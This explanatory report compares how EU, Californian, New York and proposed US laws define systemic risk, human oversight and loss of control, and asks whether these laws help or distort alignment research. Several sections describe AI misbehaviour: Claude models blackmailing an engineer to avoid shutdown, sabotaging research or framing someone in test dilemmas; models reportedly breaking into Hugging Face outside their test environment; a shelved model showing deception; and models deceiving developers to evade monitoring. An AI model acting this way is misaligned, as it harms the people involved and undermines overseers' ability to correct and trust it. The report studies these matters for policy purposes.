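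### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates *general-purpose models*, which companies build into many products, separately from high-risk systems such as hiring tools. It places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models because these models may pose *systemic risk*. Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale through the products built on them. The effect may come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

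The term "systemic risk" is older than AI law. Bank regulators use it for the danger that one bank's failure will cause others to fail. The EU's 2022 law on online services required the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, for example to elections.

Systemic risk is too broad to measure directly with a test, so the EU AI Act relies on proxies. The official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk classifies a model as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that computers perform on decimal numbers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold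 or learning that it will, but may argue that its model still poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- It must evaluate the model using standardised, up-to-date protocols, and document tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
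- It must protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, no standardised protocols existed for the first duty. Researchers had tests for particular dangers, such as the WMDP questions about weapons, but had not agreed on what score would show a systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not defer them, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The amendments did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

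| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Oversight and robustness of high-risk systems for jobs such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

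The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

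### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Engineers usually estimate the computation used in training as

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model multiplies and adds roughly once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
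|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 405 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The middle row matches the figures Meta published in 2024 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The last row is an invented example showing that the same model would need about three times as much training text to count as a "frontier model" in California.

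The American figure comes from an October 2023 order by President Biden, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold for all models.

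Training computation is the only quantity in these laws that developers could already calculate reliably when legislators chose it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. But legislators care about what a model can do, and computation measures how much work went into making it.

### What the compute threshold misses

The clearest omission from a model's training total is the computation used after training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 7 × 10¹³ operations to answer a question in 500 tokens. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays the same. Running the model has taken as much computation as training it once it has written 45 trillion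 tokens for users, three times as many as it trained on.

The laws count some of the computing done after the first round of training. California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts methods meant to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. Neither total includes the tools a customer connects to a finished model, such as a web browser or a program that lets it run code, though these can also make it more capable.

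More efficient designs can also keep a strong model below the compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. V3 performed about as well as leading American models on many tests at the time.

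The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business customers. It must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware, although the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that the threshold was meant to cover the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. As developers buy more computing power, a fixed threshold will also cover models that are well behind the best.

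### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not list every systemic risk that a developer must assess, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Most leading American developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

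That chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

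The concept of loss of control comes from alignment research. Under the Code, loss of control may arise from a model's misalignment with human intentions, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, or ability to copy or improve itself. Alignment researchers had written about most of these for years before any legislator did.

For each risk, a signatory must decide in advance what level it will accept and then gather evidence that the model stays within it. The suggested methods include benchmarks, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a harmful trait in order to study it. The signatory describes its general approach in a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model.

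This structure resembles policies that AI companies had already adopted. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. Each described capabilities that would trigger stronger precautions. None included an accepted measure of loss of control that the Code's drafters could use. A developer can count how often a model resists shutdown in an invented scenario, but researchers have not agreed on how to use that count to estimate how likely the model is to resist shutdown in real use.

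### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not apply to a language model on its own, but it would apply to a hiring tool that a company built on one. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
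- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely with a button or something similar

The developer must describe these measures in its technical documentation and user instructions. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements have several sources. Psychologists had studied automation bias among pilots since the 1990s. The stop button closely resembles the emergency stop that EU machinery law has long required on most machines. The GDPR already let people ask for human intervention in some automated decisions, and in 2019 an expert group advising the Commission listed human oversight first among its requirements for trustworthy AI.

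The Act sets no test for whether oversight is effective. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants and a recruiter reinstates 15 of them. The recruiter has corrected 75% of the wrongful rejections, but might also have reinstated 30 people whom the tool was right to reject, and might do worse late on a Friday or after the tool has been right for a month. Experiments such as Jabbour's, in which biased predictions misled clinicians, can measure automation bias in one task, but they do not give developers a general target.

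### Robustness and refusals

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure at a level appropriate to their purpose. A robust system keeps working despite errors, faults and unexpected inputs. The article also covers attacks that machine-learning researchers had described, including planted training data and *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

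Researchers had accepted ways to measure accuracy on many tasks, but robustness only in narrow cases. For image classifiers, they commonly reported the share of pictures that a model still labelled correctly after an attacker changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. There is no obvious equivalent for chatbots, because an attacker can type anything. Legislators seem to have known that measurements were lacking, because Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

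Since 2 December 2026, a newer provision of the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material if the developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. The recitals to the amendments list possible measures, including data cleaning, filters and "refusal training", which means training a model to decline certain requests. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A developer therefore needs evidence of how often its safeguards fail, but the recital gives no acceptable failure rate.

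### Who writes the technical standards

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, will supply most of the details of "effective" oversight and "appropriate" robustness. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to the committee, many of whom work for technology companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part but have no national vote. The experts draft a standard and publish it for comment, and then the national bodies vote on it.

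The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. They were late, and the 2026 amendments cite the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice substitutes for harmonised standards until they exist, but it does not carry the same presumption of conformity.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive, contains its definition of *catastrophic risk*. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

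- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. A model that manipulated an election would not meet it unless the model also did one of the three things and caused enough deaths, injuries or damage. Ten separate thefts of $200 million each would not meet it either, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion. An earlier draft of SB 53 had set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

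The law also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. To judge whether its model poses a weapons risk, a developer therefore has to compare the model's help with what is already available. Researchers do this by giving one group internet access and another group internet access plus the model, then measuring how much further the second group gets with a related but harmless task. This method existed when the law passed, but there was no accepted rule for how large a difference is too large.

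California's SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets these thresholds, how it tests for the capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and what precautions it takes. It must then follow the framework, publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The legislature stated in the law that major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent.

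From 2027, the state's technology department must review each year whether its definition of a frontier model still fits. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A numerical threshold like 10²⁶ operations meets all three criteria better than a judgment about what a model can do.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and frontier model almost word for word. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced a different version passed in 2025. Large developers must register with the state. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation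 and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Both states define a *critical safety incident* as any of four events:

| Event | Does it require actual harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or takes them without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
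| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days. *Section 1422* (2026) of New York's business law sets the deadline at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Both states require the developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

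The fourth event comes from alignment researchers' concern that a capable model might learn to hide its behaviour from the people supervising it. Researchers mostly look for this with tests designed to elicit deception. The laws exclude deception in such tests, so a developer can have a reportable incident of this kind only if it notices deception elsewhere, such as in ordinary use. Noticing it requires monitoring, and no accepted method existed for telling deliberate deception from ordinary mistakes.

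Legislators narrowed the definitions of the other three events. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's parameters and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. New York's original version covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, according to the New York State Senate's text of the 2025 bill.

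One incident shows why the wording matters. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese news service Yicai (高, 2026). If the break-in injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, California's definition would not have required OpenAI to report it unless the models had also deceived the company as the fourth event describes. New York's original wording might well have covered it.

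The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, and its examples include a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

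### Three proposals in Congress

No federal statute sets comparable duties for frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

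| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards for internal and public use |

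The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Its sponsors introduced the first version in July 2026, after publishing a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that first version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The earlier draft had defined the safety terms differently from the states. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the draft did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, or require a critical safety incident to cause actual harm. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers.

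The SAFE AI Act would add a new concept by letting CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would have to choose a unit for measuring growth before they could enforce a limit on it. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a test has gained five points but halved its errors, and on a harder test the same model might have gone from 10% to 40%. Officials would have time to work on this, since most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

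## Do legislated safety concepts help or distort alignment research?

Laws on the most capable AI models probably help alignment research when they give outsiders evidence and access, and distort it when developers can comply by doing well on a known test. There is little evidence for either effect. The EU's duties have applied only since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and nobody seems to have measured how they changed what alignment researchers work on. The available studies are mostly about whether existing tests and disclosures could do what these laws rely on them to do.

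### What a law can add

Without a law, safety testing depends on what a company is willing to pay for. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so the company has a commercial reason to fix that. They cannot tell that a model would resist shutdown in rare circumstances. If a company must assess this risk before selling a model in Europe, it has a reason to hire evaluators and pay for better tests.

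A law can also make companies share what only they know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that legislators risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. It treats California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, with companies choosing their own precautions and disclosing the results, and the government checking their claims. Alignment researchers outside the companies could use these disclosures to learn which failures happen in practice.

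Verification is the weak part of California's law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors partly agree, since they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The argument about outside checks is stronger in Europe, where the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

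### Law as a source of norms for AI systems

The most developed research programme linking law and alignment does not depend on new AI laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which a group of lawyers and computer scientists published in January 2026, proposes designing AI systems to use law in three ways:

- *Following legal rules.* An AI agent that builds a website would check whether it may use a photograph, as a human designer should, even though copyright law places no duty on the agent itself.
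- *Interpreting instructions as lawyers do.* Suppose a developer has told a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous account. The system could compare the request with earlier cases and consider what the instruction is for.
- *Borrowing legal relationships.* An assistant that spends a user's money could follow the law on people who act for others. It would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear.

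The main argument for this programme is legitimacy. At present, companies write most of the principles that guide their models, with little public involvement. In a democracy, legislators and courts make law in public, keep it up to date, give reasons, and have established ways to settle conflicts between values. The programme's proponents call legal compliance a "lower bound", because plenty of lawful conduct is harmful or unkind.

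They concede several difficulties. They say a well-aligned system must refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide, but they offer no general rule for laws that are merely unfair. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish for software. A trading tactic that is harmless when one person uses it may be harmful when millions of agents do. A system might also learn to obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose.

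Some evidence suggests that written norms can shape a model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This suggests that the specification's content matters, but it doesn't show that legal texts work better than a company's own.

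*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests one part of the programme. The researchers asked agents running on 11 models to choose an image for a commercial website, a T-shirt or cap, or a presentation to investors. The agents chose from 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half under copyright. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so an agent could always do the job lawfully. Some instructions told the agent to respect copyright, and others said not to worry about licences.

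With neutral instructions, agents chose copyrighted images about as often as people without legal training. When told to respect copyright, the agents were much more likely than people to choose a copyrighted image. Open-weight models also broke the rule more often under some kinds of pressure from users.

The test would be easy to game. The photographs looked alike, so an agent could tell them apart only by reading a copyright notice in the file's data. A developer could train an agent to check that one field, and the agent would score perfectly while still copying songs, articles or photographs that carry no notice.

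Most of the law in this programme is much older than AI, so the programme's success would not show that defining "systemic risk" in a statute is useful. Statutory definitions of AI risk do sometimes draw on older law, though. California and New York count certain AI conduct as a catastrophic risk if it would be a crime for a person to do it, which treats human law as a standard for a machine's behaviour.

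### How the same laws could distort research

A legal duty may draw effort towards work that a company can document. If a safety team of 20 assigns four people to write reports for regulators, 16 are left to study problems that nobody yet knows how to report on. Supporters of the laws can reply that writing down what a test showed, and why it is convincing, is part of good research. Large companies can also hire other people to do the paperwork. Nobody has published figures showing how much research time these laws take.

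Early definitions may also stay in use after the knowledge behind them is out of date. Programmers still use an 80% threshold that American agencies chose in 1978, and New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk within months. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors expect California's first decisions about applying SB 53 to shape the state's approach for years.

Legislators can amend a law, and there are signs that California's will change. In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). But adding duties to a law does not correct its definitions. When the EU amended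 its AI Act in July 2026, it left the computing threshold unchanged.

The most serious worry is that researchers will aim to pass a test rather than to achieve the property it was meant to detect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Proponents of legal alignment accept that the law applies to their own benchmarks, and recommend that experts also try to make a model act illegally in ways the benchmarks do not cover.

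### What popular benchmarks cover

It would be easiest for regulators to ask for scores on tests that developers already use. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such tests cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The study took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which leading companies commonly report, and used a language model to sort the questions by the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

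| What the Code is concerned with | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
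| Ability to do AI research by itself | 0 |

Coverage is thinner than even the large numbers suggest. Most of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a falsehood. Prandi and colleagues linked 0.4% of all questions to loss of control. Nearly all of those concern "misalignment" and mostly test knowledge of the ethical theories covered in philosophy exams, so a model could answer them perfectly and still resist being shut down.

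The researchers also put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88%, but that figure includes questions about falsehoods and bias. The 642 questions about manipulation itself are 0.3% of the total. If a regulator accepted the broader count, a company could submit results from a general-knowledge exam as evidence that its model will not manipulate voters.

The zeros apply only to the widely reported question sets that Prandi and colleagues chose to study. They left out specialised tests of whether models act autonomously or deceive people, by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They also excluded SecureBio's biology test, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The study therefore shows that popular benchmarks cannot demonstrate compliance with the Code, but not that nobody was testing for loss of control.

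The study is also a small example of a law influencing research, since it takes its categories from the Code and proposes a benchmark built around them. The benchmark would help alignment research if it led researchers to create realistic tests of evading oversight, but would distort it if they wrote a few hundred multiple-choice questions on each category and treated the gap as closed.

Turning legal text into test data can introduce errors. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a data set of legal rules matched with real cases, includes among its rules the California legislature's finding that some developers' safety reporting was inadequate. It labels the French company Mistral's limited documentation of its Mixtral models as a violation. But a legislative finding explains why a law is needed and imposes no duty. Mistral also released the first of these models in late 2023, about two years before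 the law passed, and trained it with far less computation than the law's threshold. A model trained on such examples could learn to treat anything criticised in a law as illegal.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers had found a related problem before these laws applied. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety, and investigated which safety benchmarks made this possible.

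They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model. The combination was the one along which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in their scores. They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

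ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if four models come in the same order on both tests except that the last two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
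| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability more closely than a typical capability test did. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. In the last two rows, more capable models did worse, so progress on those measures could not come from capability alone.

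A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful to a regulator. If a larger model repeats fewer dangerous myths about medicine, its users are safer whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters more when a funder or a legislator wants to know whether *alignment research* is making progress, because the score would have risen without that research. The figures are from 2024 and describe models such as Llama 3, so the correlations may differ for current models.

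### When training targets the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows how a developer can improve a test score without much improving the model. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads in company emails that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being shut down.

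The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with more data.

Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader automated audit. Anthropic had used such cases to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

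Training worked better with a quite different set of examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. This training reduced misbehaviour on the original tests by about as much, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and gave the best overall result on the audit. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

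No law was involved, but the finding bears directly on compliance tests. Suppose that 20 of 100 models would behave dangerously in use, and that a regulator's test fails 16 of these and 8 of the 80 safe models. Of the 76 models that pass, four are dangerous, or about 5%. Developers then train their models on cases similar to those in the test until 19 of the dangerous models and all the safe ones pass. Now 19 of the 99 passing models are dangerous, or about 19%. The regulator learns almost nothing from a pass, because 20% of all the models are dangerous.

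Developers need not be dishonest to train a model to the test. An engineer who sees a model fail a test will naturally add examples of the right behaviour, as Anthropic's engineers did. A law that makes the score a condition of sale gives engineers one more reason to do so. The standardised evaluations that the AI Act requires make models comparable, but they also add to the problem because developers can see what to train for.

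The best reply is that a regulator can keep its test cases secret and change them often, as examiners do. Kutasov and colleagues needed a separate audit to tell which training had worked, and a law could require an independent evaluator to run one. That would help alignment research as well as compliance, since researchers outside the company would learn which training methods carry over to new situations. However, these experiments used Anthropic's smaller models and its own audits, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that the results may not generalise to other companies or to more capable systems.

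### Did reporting change once the law required it?

Many of the largest developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said soon afterwards that the companies it covered were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). If she is right, the law may have affected the quality of their reporting more than whether they reported at all.

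*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to measuring that quality. Zhu collected every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. A company might say nothing about a change, or say that it had "updated its evaluations" without revealing that it had dropped one.

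Companies failed to clearly announce 64% of important changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. A duty to list the changes would let outsiders see each commitment a company had dropped. Anthropic already publishes versions of one of its safety policies with every change marked.

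The study shows one clear sign of legal influence. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document promises a list of changes with justifications within 30 days, in nearly the same words as the California law. But Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu looked for them, so nobody outside the company could check the list against the texts.

Zhu's figures do not show whether reporting improved after the duties began, because they combine revisions from before and after. A language model did the initial coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. A better test would compare how clearly the same companies announced their changes before and after January 2026, with developers that the California law does not cover as a comparison group. It would also have to consider that companies have a reason to promise less once a state can penalise them for breaking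 their own frameworks. The many weakened commitments are consistent with this, but some of them predate the law.

### Explanations for borrowers and for engineers

Research on explaining AI allows a rough comparison between work the law encouraged, such as explaining loan refusals to applicants, and work it mostly did not address. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, grew largely without legal demand, although companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind built teams to do it.

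The two kinds of research answer different questions. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know what would have changed the decision, such as an income of €40,000, whereas an alignment researcher wants to know whether a model that gives a reassuring answer is calculating something else internally. To find out, the researcher looks for patterns of activity in the model that correspond to concepts, then changes them to see how the model's behavior changes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in one Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

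This kind of experiment can show that an internal pattern affects behaviour, which many explanations written for borrowers are not meant to do. But even a perfect description of a neural network would not meet the EU court's standard for explanations if the person affected could not understand it.

The GDPR favoured explanations that served a different group of people, so it would be unfair to say that it distorted interpretability research by favouring the wrong kind. It could still have done harm by drawing researchers away from studying models' internals, but there is little sign of that. Most leading authors on explainable AI had published nothing on neural networks before they joined the field, according to Berkouk and colleagues, so few would probably have done mechanistic interpretability instead.

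The growth of mechanistic interpretability shows that alignment research can grow without legal demand when companies find it useful. It does not show whether research that companies find inconvenient would do the same. Berkouk and colleagues point out that ideas of what makes a good explanation form during research, influenced by businesses, among others, before any regulator adopts them. If a future law required companies to inspect their models' internals, it would probably adopt the companies' own standard for a successful inspection.

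### Company standards and antitrust law

Companies sometimes act on alignment tests that no law has specified. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

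This episode is good evidence that internal standards can be strict enough to delay a product. It also weakens the claim that alignment tests matter only when a regulator demands them. But OpenAI wrote the standards and judged the results, and it could relax the standards under commercial pressure. The European duties were also already in force, so the episode does not show what the company would have done without any law.

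Other laws may discourage companies from working together on safety. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay risky models could appear to do that. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

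The companies disagree about how much antitrust law limits joint safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sharing a test for deception should carry much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date, so guidance confirming this might be enough for most joint research. No public record shows how many joint projects companies have abandoned for fear of a lawsuit.

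### Human oversight, systemic risk and loss of control

How much a legislated concept helps depends on whether anyone could measure it when it became law, who checks, and whose need it serves.

| Concept | Measurable beforehand? | Who checks? | Whose need does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Only in particular tasks | For most high-risk systems, the developer | People affected by decisions, and staff who use the system |
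| Systemic risk | Only through stand-ins such as training computation | The developer, then the AI Office | Regulators deciding which models to supervise |
| Loss of control | Only in invented scenarios | The developer, then the AI Office | The public, including alignment researchers |

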